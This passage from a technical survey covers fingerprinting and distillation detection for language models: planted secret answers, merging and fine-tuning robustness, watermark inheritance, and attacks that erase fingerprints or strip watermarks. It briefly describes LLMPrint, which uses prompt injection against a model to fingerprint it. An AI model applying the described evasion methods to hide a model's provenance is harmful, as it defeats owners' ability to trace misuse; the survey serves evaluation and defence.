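*CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over a conversation. A user might say "I don't like drinking water" and then, in the next turn, "I drank three bottles of water today." The owner trains the model to give a fixed reply to such contradictions and to answer normally in similar conversations without one. Because the model learns a rule, the owner can write new triggers if the old ones become public. None of 5,000 conversations sampled from a public dataset triggered the reply.

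Other methods plant knowledge instead of a fixed reply. In EverTracer, the owner trains the model on 100 passages from a news dataset. To test a suspect model, the owner replaces 30% of the tokens in each passage and measures how far the passage's log-probability falls. It tends to fall further if the model has memorised the passage. Some passages would lose more than others in any model, so the owner subtracts the fall in a reference model trained on 1,000 other passages from the same source. After later fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, the test detected 76–79% of the passages with this correction and 12–16% without it. The test requires the suspect's API to return probabilities.

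In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a model on more than 300 short narratives about two invented families. The owner later gives a suspect model the first half of each narrative and measures how many words its continuation shares with the real second half. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) teach a model to build its concluding sentences in particular ways when it answers questions in one subject, such as mathematics or medicine. Their method, PROSE, looks for the relations between the parts of the sentence, so the wording can vary.

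All of these methods need separate training or editing for each fingerprint, which is inconvenient for a company that wants to give every customer a differently marked copy. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network that converts a description of a fingerprint into the necessary weight changes in one step.

### Finding queries without planting anything

If a model is already public, its owner can look for queries that it happens to answer distinctively. ProFLingo starts with a common-sense question and a wrong answer, such as "Where does the sun rise?" and "in the north". Without changing the model's weights, it searches for a string of tokens to put before the question, keeping changes that make the wrong answer more probable. With the same string, a derived model should often give the wrong answer too because it has inherited most of the weights, while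 an independent model should answer normally.

The resulting strings look even stranger than Instructional Fingerprinting's queries, with a perplexity above 11,000. Randomly deleting 5% of their characters cut ProFLingo's success on Llama-2-7B from 100% to 26%.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, exploit the known weakness that instructions hidden in a language model's input can take control of its answers. Their method, LLMPrint, optimises prompts that make the original model consistently prefer certain tokens over others. The verifier then checks whether the suspect has the same preferences. Because LLMPrint doesn't require planting, Hu and colleagues could test it much more widely than is usual for planted fingerprints, on five base models and about 700 further trained or quantized variants. They report high true positive rates and false positive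 rates near zero. This is better evidence about ordinary development than a test on three or four marked copies, though it doesn't cover merging or pruning.

### What a success rate counts

A score of 60% can mean different things for different methods. For FPEdit or Chain&Hash, it means the model gave the secret answer 60% of the time, which an independent model would almost never do. For EverTracer, it means the test flagged 60% of the planted passages at a threshold that also flags up to 5% of passages the model never saw. KinGuard reports an AUC, for which guessing scores 50%, and an unmarked Llama-2-7B scored 55%. A KinGuard score of 62% is therefore weak evidence, even though it is higher than another method's 50%.

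PROSE gives a single verdict for each model. The verifier asks 100 questions and counts the answers with the planted structure. Sun and colleagues estimate that an unmarked model produces it by chance at most 2.95% of the time. To keep the false positive rate for whole models below one in a thousand, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22. The calculation assumes that one answer doesn't affect the next and that the unmarked models they tested are typical. PROSE passed in all 57 combinations of model and condition, but several of those conditions only changed how the model sampled its answers.

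A model can also lose most of a fingerprint's planted answers and still be identifiable. Suppose an owner plants ten answers, and an unrelated model would give each one with a probability of one in a thousand. If the answers are independent, the chance that an unrelated model gives two or more of them is about 1 in 22,000. A success rate of 20% or 30% can therefore be good evidence of lineage, though a rate of 0% provides none. Sun and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Instructional Fingerprinting, which passes their test if at least one of its eight queries works.

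### Why merging dilutes a planted answer

When a developer merges a fingerprinted model with a clean one, the share of the fingerprinted model determines how much of the planted change remains. Define the margin as the model's score for the secret answer minus its score for the best other answer. If the model always picks the highest score, it gives the secret answer whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is −4 in the clean model and +6 in the fingerprinted one, and that it changes linearly with the fingerprinted model's share s. Then

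margin = −4(1 − s) + 6s = 10s − 4.

In an equal blend, the margin is +1 and the blended model gives the secret answer. When the fingerprinted model's share is 30%, the margin is −1 and the blended model gives its ordinary answer. It stops giving the secret answer below a 40% share. Each secret answer has its own margins, so the answers in a set disappear at different shares.

Assuming that the scores change linearly is a simplification. A weighted average changes the weights linearly, but the scores depend on those weights through dozens of nonlinear layers. The highest-scoring rival answer may also change as the weights do.

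In the EverTracer experiments, Xu and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Mistral-7B with the instruction-following version of the same model. The table shows success rates for task arithmetic, which here amounts to a weighted average.

| Share of fingerprinted model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain&Hash | ProFLingo | EverTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 77% | 93% |
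| 60% | 88% | 10% | 69% | 93% |
| 50% | 88% | 0% | 54% | 87% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 46% | 78% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 66% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 26% |

Chain&Hash loses most of its answers between 70% and 60%, and Instructional Fingerprinting loses its answers mainly between 50% and 30%. The example suggests that they differ because a clean model already strongly favors a particular answer to an ordinary question, so Chain&Hash starts from a very negative margin. A clean model probably doesn't strongly favor any answer to the gibberish that Instructional Fingerprinting uses.

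ProFLingo does better at 10% than at 40%. This would make no sense for a planted answer, but ProFLingo uses queries that the researchers optimised on Mistral-7B without planting anything in it. The other model in the merge also descends from Mistral-7B, so it probably responds to many of the same queries. Like the signals tested on EvoLLM-JP-7B, ProFLingo can identify the family but not the particular models in the merge.

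The merging method can matter more than the fingerprinted model's share. Ties-merging takes each model's changes from the common base, keeps only the largest, discards those whose sign conflicts with the majority, and averages the rest. Suppose the fingerprinted model raises a weight by 0.5, and the other model's change to that weight is too small to keep. At a 10% share, an ordinary weighted average would preserve 0.05 of the increase. Ties averages only over the models that still have a change there, so it can preserve the whole 0.5. This may be why, under Ties at a 10% share, EverTracer recognised 96% of its passages and Instructional Fingerprinting still had 62.5% of its answers. Chain&Hash dropped to 10% even at a 90% share, perhaps because its changes are small and Ties removes them in the first step.

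The other experiments used different partners. *CTCC* reports that Chain&Hash failed when a fingerprinted Llama-2-7B was merged with WizardMath-7B, even when the fingerprinted model made up 80% of the merge. With the same partner, KinGuard's score stayed close to 100% at every ratio. Wang and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Llama-2-7B with its chat version. FPEdit kept 99% of its answers when the fingerprinted model made up 80% of the merge, and 58% when it made up 70%. UTF kept all of its answers at 70%, probably because the chat version had also learned almost nothing about the rare tokens and so had no strong competing answer.

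### Fine-tuning

Overlapping teams at Zhejiang University developed EverTracer, CTCC and KinGuard, and used the same three datasets in their fine-tuning tests: 6,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 15,000 instructions from Dolly and 52,000 from Alpaca. They trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and went through each dataset once or twice. The table gives the success rates on Llama-2-7B.

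| Method | ShareGPT | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain&Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProFLingo | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| CTCC | 91% | 97% | 41% |
| EverTracer, XSum passages | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| KinGuard (AUC) | 98% | 62% | 69% |

The three rival methods have exactly the same scores in all three papers, even when the researchers delete random characters from the queries. The teams almost certainly reused one set of measurements, so their reports that Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash fail on Llama-2-7B rest on a single experiment.

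Chain&Hash also failed elsewhere. It scored 0% on Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3 after training on each of the three datasets, and at most 10% on Qwen2.5. Instructional Fingerprinting's scores varied much more, from 0% on Llama 3 to between 75% and 100% on Mistral. The new methods have weaknesses too. EverTracer recognised at least 82% of its XSum passages in 11 of 12 cases, but only 15% in the other, Mistral after training on Alpaca. With passages from another news collection, AG News, its rates ranged from 18% to 90%. An owner who picked passages without testing them could get a much weaker fingerprint.

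Instructional Fingerprinting did far better in Wang and colleagues' tests. On Llama-2-7B, it kept between 33% and 86% of its answers, depending on the dataset and type of training. The Zhejiang tests found none on that model. On the instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B, it kept all of them. Xu and colleagues, who tested the base version, offer a partial explanation for their low figures. They planted the fingerprint with LoRA instead of training the whole model, so the model may have memorized it less well. They also note that the original paper's near-perfect results came from a variant that requires access to the suspect model's weights, and that the version closest to theirs kept only about 40%.

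These training runs are short compared with what some developers do. In Wang and colleagues' longest run, the model processed 156,000 examples. At a generous 1,000 tokens each, that is 156 million tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the 500 billion used to turn Llama-2-7B into CodeLlama. The results are relevant to someone adapting a model on a modest budget, but they don't show whether a planted fingerprint would survive continued pretraining, as some of the weight signals did.

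### Pruning and quantization

Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B under four rules with LLM-Pruner, which removes groups of connected weights. Instructional Fingerprinting lost all of its answers under every rule. Chain&Hash, the weakest method under fine-tuning, kept 30% to 70% of its answers. ProFLingo kept at most 24%, and EverTracer recognised 13% to 72% of its passages.

Pruning 5% of the model by the sum of the weights' absolute values doubled its perplexity on a standard text collection, from 48 to 99. Removing 20% by a rule that estimates how much each part matters to the model's predictions raised perplexity only to 66. EverTracer's best result, 72%, came under this gentler rule. CTCC did worse under it, keeping 65% of its replies, compared with 91% when the researchers removed a random 20%. Damage to the model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to damage to its fingerprint.

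Wang and colleagues again found much better results for Instructional Fingerprinting than the EverTracer tests did. After they pruned 5% of the weights by absolute size, the fingerprint kept an average of 92% of its answers across four models, including Llama-2-7B. If Llama-2-7B had scored 0%, as in those tests, the average could not have exceeded 75%, so the two teams must have planted the fingerprint or pruned the model differently.

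Quantization is milder and should change only answers that the model narrowly favored. At 8 bits per weight, nearly every method kept nearly all of its answers. Prompt2Fingerprint's success rate was between 94% and 100% across 15 models, although the model's answers only need to move significantly closer to the target text for a fingerprint to count as successful. At 4 bits, CTCC lost nothing on Llama-2-7B or Mistral, while ProFLingo fell from 92% to 73% on Mistral.

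Li and colleagues show how accepting several answers to a query can help it keep working after a model is quantized. Before 4-bit quantization, one of the five acceptable answers to one query accounted for nearly 40% of their Llama model's successes on it. Afterwards the model never gave that answer, but another answer's share rose to more than 40%, so the query still worked.

### Two sets of results for FPEdit

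FPEdit has some of the best results in this literature when its inventors test it, but some much worse ones when Li and colleagues compare it with MCEdit.

| Change to the model | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% on average | 80% to 99.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 94% to 100% | 33% to 73% |
| 4-bit quantization | 99.5% on average | 15% to 83% |
| Pruning | 90% to 100% on average, with 5–20% removed | 8% to 87%, with 30–40% removed |
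| Merging | 58% at a ratio of 7 to 3 | 4% at a ratio of 1 to 0.4 |

Part of the gap comes from harsher tests by Li and colleagues, who pruned far more of each model than Wang and colleagues did. They fine-tuned on fewer examples, but raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) as high as they could without training breaking down. The merging ratios were nearly the same, since 1 to 0.4 gives the fingerprinted model about 71% of the total weight, but the merging methods and partner models differed.

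The fingerprint may also have been weaker from the start. Li and colleagues edited later layers and used different models, including Qwen3-8B, which had most of the lowest scores. Their Mistral model with an FPEdit fingerprint gave the secret answer only 80% of the time before they changed anything. They used the same settings for every method built on the same editing technique, and those settings may have suited MCEdit better. MCEdit's second version kept between 74% and 91% after the same fine-tuning.

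Both teams were promoting their own methods, but their numbers may both be correct. FPEdit's 94–100% applies to particular models, layers and training settings, and an owner planting a fingerprint can't know which settings someone else will use later. Before releasing the model, the owner can at least test a marked copy by training it at the highest workable learning rate.

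## Distillation experiments: what a student carries from its teacher

A planted fingerprint reaches a derived model because the developer copied the weights that hold it. A distilled student inherits none of its teacher's weights. If it starts from random weights, nothing in training pushes its individual units to match the teacher's, because many sets of weights can produce similar answers. If it starts from an existing base model, as most students do, a weight test finds that base but not the teacher.

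*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* tested whether existing methods could identify a student's teacher, using 64 students, one for every combination of four teachers, four small starting models and four datasets. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and HuRef scored 0.494, attention statistics 0.500 and REEF 0.514. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the three linked any student to its teacher. Three older black-box methods scored between 0.500 and 0.501, so general resemblance between two models' answers doesn't reveal the teacher either.

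Starting weights also affect what a student can learn from text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that hidden traits pass from teacher to student mainly when both models have the same starting weights. A company that distils a competitor's model usually starts from a different base, so a verifier needs a signal that any student would pick up.

### Watermarks in the teacher's answers

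The teacher's owner can put such a signal into the text with a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that readers are unlikely to notice but the owner can measure. In the KGW scheme, published in 2023, the teacher uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before it writes each new token. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. If the only candidates were one green and one red token, each equally likely, δ = 2 would raise the green token's probability from 50% to 88%.

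To test a text of T tokens, the owner reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens, G. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

With γ = 0.5, about 500 of every 1,000 tokens in unmarked text should be green. A count of 560 gives z = 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.00007. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, works differently but also biases the choice of each token based on the tokens before it.

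A student learns the watermark because it is trained to predict the teacher's next token, and the teacher's text contains more green tokens than it otherwise would. In 2024, Sander and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity", and Gu and colleagues also showed that students can learn a watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from this earlier work, obtained even when the test prompts were not in the student's training data.

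Pan and colleagues also found a limit when they trained Llama-7B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat. They tested the student's text a million tokens at a time, and the table shows the median p-values.

| Preceding tokens that determine the bias | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰²⁷ |
| One | about 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | about 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
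| Two | about 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

If the watermark's green list doesn't depend on preceding tokens, the student has only one list to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 lists if the list depends on one preceding token and 2.5 billion if it depends on two. The student sees most of those pairs rarely or never, and Pan and colleagues found that students inherited almost no bias after rare pairs. A student may therefore show no detectable watermark even when the watermark is easy to detect in the teacher's text.

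### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A plain watermark favours all green tokens equally, including tokens that would make an answer wrong. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, favour the tokens that should do most to make a student's later text green. The owner doesn't know which model the student will be, so a small public model, the proxy, stands in for it. The teacher writes each token as follows:

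1. The secret key and the last two tokens determine the green list.
2. The proxy assigns a probability qₜ to every possible next token t. The sum over the green tokens is L.
3. Each token gets a score Δₜ, which is qₜ(1 − L) for a green token and −qₜL for a red one.
4. The teacher adds λΔₜ to the token's own log-probability, where λ sets the strength of the fingerprint, and samples from the result.

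The formula for Δₜ is derived from how training on token t changes a student's weights. Training moves them in the direction that makes t more probable, ∇log qₜ. The owner wants that move to increase L as well, so the ideal score is the inner product ⟨∇log qₜ, ∇L⟩. Calculating it exactly for every token would be too slow, so Xu and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens' scores are perpendicular and equally long. The inner product then reduces to Δₜ, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking. The assumption holds exactly if only the proxy's last layer is trainable, and is an approximation for real students.

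Suppose the teacher and the proxy both give a red token a probability of 99.5% and a green one 0.5%. A plain watermark with δ = 5 raises the green token to 43%, which would often cause a mistake in the middle of a calculation. Antidistillation fingerprinting with λ = 64 raises it only to about 0.9%. If the two tokens were equally likely, the same λ would make the teacher choose the green one almost every time. The method therefore applies most of its bias when either token would be acceptable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy was about 80% with either setting.

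To test a suspect, the owner gives it the beginnings of n texts and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. If the suspect's output doesn't depend on the key, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

With γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, a green share of 51% gives a bound of 0.14, and 52% gives 0.0003. If the suspect's service returns only text, the owner samples one token per beginning and counts the green ones.

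The experiments used 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 8,192 conversation prompts from OASST1 and 674 programming tasks from MBPP. For mathematics and conversation, the teacher was a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either the same model as the proxy or Llama-3.2-3B, to represent a student whose architecture the owner didn't guess. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave stronger evidence of distillation than a plain watermark at the same quality of teacher output, for both students and in all three domains. At one level of accuracy on GSM8K, for example, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01.

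A p-value of 0.01 is weak grounds for an accusation, but Xu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 100 students trained on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest setting, with a Llama student that returned only text, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the plain watermark 24%, with no false matches. Marking lowered the teacher's accuracy to 67% with the new method and 66% with the plain watermark. Few companies would serve paying customers a model that gets a third of school problems wrong, but an owner who accepted only the milder loss, to 80%, would detect fewer students. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to users suspected of distillation. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and in the researchers' tests the evidence weakened as the marked share fell, with neither method working well at small shares.

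The owner in these experiments also had unusually good information. The test texts were new, but the teacher wrote them from the same prompts that produced the student's training data. A real owner would have to guess which of its many logged queries the suspect used. Supplying the exact training texts made both methods much stronger but reduced the new method's advantage. The new method then performed about the same as the plain watermark on MBPP and had no clear advantage for the Llama student on GSM8K.

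### Tracing a teacher without a watermark

Model owners can't watermark answers that someone has already collected, so they have to look for habits that a student picks up from its teacher without a watermark. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on answers from five possible teachers. Comparing the student's wording with each teacher's was barely better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.52. Measuring how predictable the student's text was to each teacher also failed to identify the right one. The researchers then replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog slept" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A classifier using common four-word patterns of these tags picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier's scores come from the paper's results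 table, and its text gives lower figures for some tasks.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They measure loss, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Suppose the loss fell from 1.2 to 0.8 on DeepSeek-R1's answers and from 0.7 to 0.6 on Llama's. The larger drop points to R1 as the teacher, even though the student's loss is still lower on Llama's answers. This comparison requires the probabilities that both versions assign to a given text, so it won't work through an API that returns only answers.

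The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained, and for seven public models trained on R1's outputs. In one small student, 32 training examples were enough. But when the researchers hid R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Many companies don't show their models' full reasoning, so the method is least reliable for some of the teachers most likely to be at issue.

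Rawat and colleagues also tested whether their method can reject a list that lacks the true teacher, using a threshold for how far the first candidate must lead the second. With thresholds set on students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of 19 students and made no false matches when the true teacher was removed from the list. With thresholds set on other teachers' students, it wrongly named a substitute for five of the 19. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, reran the test on 19 students with the same bases and teachers. They detected 11. They found three false matches with the first kind of threshold and ten with the second.

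Jang and colleagues' own method, SCOUT, needs only text. It counts grammatical patterns of three to five words, discards the 15% that vary least between candidate teachers, and measures how far the student's counts are from each candidate's. It then corrects for candidates that resemble all the others. For example, a student's distance might be 0.30 from model A and 0.28 from model B, while the other candidates average 0.40 from A and 0.29 from B, with a typical spread of 0.05 in both cases. SCOUT picks A because the student is two spreads closer to A than expected and only 0.2 spreads closer to B.

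Some of these habits are easy to see. Llama-3.3-70B organises its answers under headings such as "## Step 1", Qwen3-8B often writes "Let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out subjects and articles. The older Llama-3-70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers to one set of mathematics problems.

To see whether such habits survive further training, Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other developers had trained from two R1-distilled Qwen models. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts.

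| Method | Maths, OMI | Maths, s1 | Conversation, OASST1 | Conversation, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Earlier-version test, using the original Qwen base | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Earlier-version test, using the R1-distilled parent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The earlier-version test fails with the distilled parent because that model already has R1's habits, so the comparison measures only the later training. The test also does poorly on conversation even with the right base, so that problem is more general.

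SCOUT's perfect result depends on what share of the patterns it discards. With OASST1 prompts, it traced all 12 models when it discarded 10% or 15%, but only five at 5% and one at 25%. In a separate test on 19 newly distilled mathematics students, discarding 15% produced no false matches when the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates. Discarding 25% produced false matches for 13 or all 19, depending on how the researchers set the threshold. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout, but a verifier with a different list of candidates can't assume 15% is still safe.

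DistillTrace, the method in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, also tests how well the teacher predicts the student's text, but adds a control. It subtracts the teacher's average confidence in other models' answers to the same question, because some answers are easy for any model to predict. With 200 questions and four reference models, its AUC was 0.851, compared with 0.5 for the older methods. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 21 of 64 students (33%). Ordinary changes to how the student was run lowered this detection rate to 19% when the student could look up documents, 12% when the researchers changed its system prompt and 10% when they changed how it sampled its answers.

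An auditor who has the suspected training data can test whether a student trained on particular examples. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities the student assigns to the tokens it generates. The test identifies the data but not the teacher that produced it. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, calibrates its test on "shadow" models that the auditor trains for comparison. This test detected every distilled suspect without a false match, but the auditor needed examples from the suspect's training data and had to assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure. Training enough shadow models could also be expensive if the suspect is large.

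### Paraphrasing, mixing and further training

Pan and colleagues tested three ways of removing an inherited watermark. The first paraphrased the teacher's answers before training. The second also steered the paraphrases away from the patterns that the watermark was inferred to favour. The third, neutralisation, left the training data unchanged and counteracted the watermark's bias while the student generated text. The table gives median p-values for the Llama-7B student.

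| Watermark and preceding tokens used | Tokens tested | No removal | Paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, none | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| KGW, one | 30,000 | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.0000001 | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| KGW, two | 1 million | 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, one | 30,000 | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the evidence but also much of the benefit of distillation. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the student scored 2.64 before distillation and 3.86 to 4.24 after it. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the distilled students' scores by 15% to 32%, and targeted paraphrasing lowered them by 26% to 51%. One student ended at 2.01, below its score before distillation. Preparing the data took 32 to 37 hours on eight GPUs.

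Neutralisation took under four hours to prepare and never lowered the score by more than 5%. Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly, but judging by their figures, it doesn't seem to fully remove the stronger watermarks. For KGW with one preceding token, the p-value fell from 0.099 to 0.034 to 0.012 as the test grew from 10,000 to 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. A weak but real bias would produce this pattern. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Neutralisation also works only while the evader controls how the student generates text. If the evader publishes the weights, a verifier can run the model without neutralisation.

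Training a student on several teachers can weaken a watermark even when no one tries to remove it. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two KGW teachers whose green and red lists were exact opposites, the biases cancelled. The p-values were 0.28 and 0.72, compared with about 10⁻²⁸ for either teacher alone. Exact opposites are unlikely in practice, but mixing a KGW teacher with a SynthID teacher also weakened the evidence, giving p-values of 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.003. Detection kept getting harder as the number of KGW teachers with random keys grew, while the student's performance stayed about the same. Developers who combine data from several companies may therefore lose the watermarks by accident.

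A student model can keep phrasing habits from more than one teacher. Dream-7B, a language model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues found that it moved towards both teachers' patterns, and that four later versions kept some of each. They also followed 13 public models through later stages of training. In every one, the teacher's patterns appeared during distillation and remained detectable after preference training (which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer) and reinforcement learning.

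Much of that later training rewarded good answers without giving the model a new style to copy. Ten of the 12 R1 descendants had no further R1 answers to learn from. Training on another teacher's text is more likely to replace the old style, and Jang and colleagues report that a later round of training on examples can make the first teacher impossible to identify. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about a model's earlier training. Rawat and colleagues leave open whether their test would identify the writer, the rewriter, both or neither when one model writes the training data and another rewrites it.

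### Resemblance without distillation

The web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. A developer who trains a model on recent web pages will include some of it without querying any chatbot, and the model may learn the same turns of phrase as a deliberately distilled student. It may even call itself ChatGPT, because people have posted many conversations in which the assistant gives that name. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation, unless undistilled models trained on similar web text rarely make the same mistake.

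Rawat and colleagues found a possible case of this when they tested whether students inherit a habit of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. A model without the habit should score about zero on their test, and four students trained on o1's answers scored between 0.057 and 0.073. The researchers chose three Google Gemma 3 models as controls because they didn't expect them to be distilled from o1, but these also scored significantly above zero, two at 0.007 and one at 0.037. The older Gemma 2 models showed no such effect. The Gemma 3 developers may have used web text containing o1's answers, or these characters may have become more common for another reason. Rawat and colleagues treat the habit as a clue, not as sufficient evidence.

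Comparing a suspect model with an earlier version is especially vulnerable to changes in the web between the two. For GPT-OSS, Rawat and colleagues had no recent earlier version, so they used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. They found that the likeliest teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and a preview of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. But almost any model trained on the web of the 2020s would predict chatbot reasoning better than GPT-2 XL does, and the researchers call the result highly uncertain. Their comparison for the finished QwQ-32B is stronger. R1 was released in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025, and it ranked clearly ahead of the other candidates. This fits distillation from R1, but R1's answers were also circulating publicly by then, so the comparison can't establish how they reached the training data.

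Possible teachers also resemble one another. DeepSeek-R1's closest matches included o1 and the QwQ preview, so a student of one could look like a student of another. Jang and colleagues found that adding closely related models to the list of candidates sharply reduced SCOUT's ability to identify the exact teacher.

The existing tests provide little evidence about how often web text causes false matches. Both teams removed the true teacher from the list, which checks whether a student of one model gets attributed to another, but not what happens to a model that wasn't distilled from any teacher. SCOUT correctly cleared two such models, the original Qwen2.5-Math bases, but these came out before R1 and can't have picked up its text from the web. A better control would be a set of models trained on web text from after the teacher's release, by developers who can document that they didn't deliberately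 train on chatbot answers.

Watermarks avoid part of this problem, because an unrelated chatbot's text won't favour one company's secret green lists. The statistics still need checking. In Pan and colleagues' tests of SynthID with no preceding tokens, students of an unmarked teacher had median p-values between 0.97 and 0.999, when a well-calibrated test would give about 0.5. That error makes a false accusation less likely, but with a different key a similar error might make one more likely. Even a sound test shows only that the suspect model was trained on marked text. If customers post enough of a watermarked chatbot's answers online, a developer who trains a model on web text could give it the mark without using the chatbot.

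## Attack studies: removing or hiding the evidence

In an attack study, researchers act as an evader who knows how a lineage test works. They try to make a derived model fail the test, then measure how useful the model still is. Measuring usefulness is essential because anyone can defeat a lineage test by damaging the model so badly that nobody would want to use it.

A successful attack proves that a test has a weakness, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the test is sound, since someone else may find a better attack. The evidence is even weaker when the test's inventors carried out the attack, because they have little reason to keep looking for ways to break their own test.

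### Training a model to fail the test

TrFP compares how two models' hidden states change from layer to layer as the models process the same test texts. It assumes that an evader knows the whole method but not the texts. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, the attacker fine-tunes a copied model both to predict text well and to get a low TrFP score. The attacker doesn't have the owner's texts, so trains on 200 questions from TruthfulQA instead. The owner tests the model with 200 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. For both Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, the score on the attacker's texts fell rapidly towards −1, the lowest possible value, but the score on the owner's texts stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout.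 Strengthening the attack soon stopped lowering the score on the owner's texts but kept damaging the model.

The training apparently changed how the models process the attacker's texts more than how they process text in general. TrFP's resistance therefore depends on the owner keeping the test texts secret. Leaked texts should be easy to replace, because the method worked with five different collections, including texts about privacy and social bias. With each collection, it scored the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B well above six unrelated models. But the experiment used only one set of substitute texts, and an evader might do better with a larger and more varied set. The researchers leave stronger attacks to later work.

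SELF uses no secret texts and computes its fingerprint from the query and key matrices alone, so an evader can calculate exactly the score that the verifier will get. *SELF* reports an untargeted attack that trained Llama-2-7B to move away from its original fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17, well under the match threshold of 24, even after the model's performance had badly degraded. A targeted attack trained the model towards the fingerprint of the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. The distance to Qwen fell only from about 57 to 53, and the model remained about 6 from the original Llama. Meanwhile, its perplexity on a standard text collection rose as high as 4,071. The paper treats 60 as unacceptable because older and much smaller networks do better.

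They also pruned Llama-2-7B with SliceGPT, which removes whole rows and columns from the weight matrices. The model crossed the same quality limit at a pruning ratio of 25%, and its fingerprint still matched.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because an attack that ruins a model so thoroughly shows little about what a patient evader could do. Ordinary development has also moved some models further from their base models, by SELF distance, than the attack did. The distance between Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version is 21.0. The distance between Llama-2-7B and the smaller Sheared-Llama, measured after pruning but before further training, is 23.3, only just inside the threshold. The attacks also omit the unequal rescaling that RMSNorm allows. Unless the verifier corrects for it, this rescaling changes SELF's singular values without reducing the model's quality.

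### Erasing planted fingerprints

A planted fingerprint depends on a memorised link between a secret query and its answer. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) break such links without knowing any of the queries. They briefly retrain the model to disrupt memorised associations in general, then train it on ordinary conversations to repair the damage. The whole process uses fewer than 1,000 examples.

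In tests of three fingerprinting schemes on three models, the attack reduced the share of secret queries that worked from 100% to 0% in all nine cases. The table shows the perplexity of each fingerprinted model before the attack and after the repair.

| Model | Instructional Fingerprinting | UTF | Chain&Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.8 → 7.3 | 9.3 → 4.5 | 6.7 → 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 → 6.9 | 5.0 → 4.1 | 5.1 → 4.0 |
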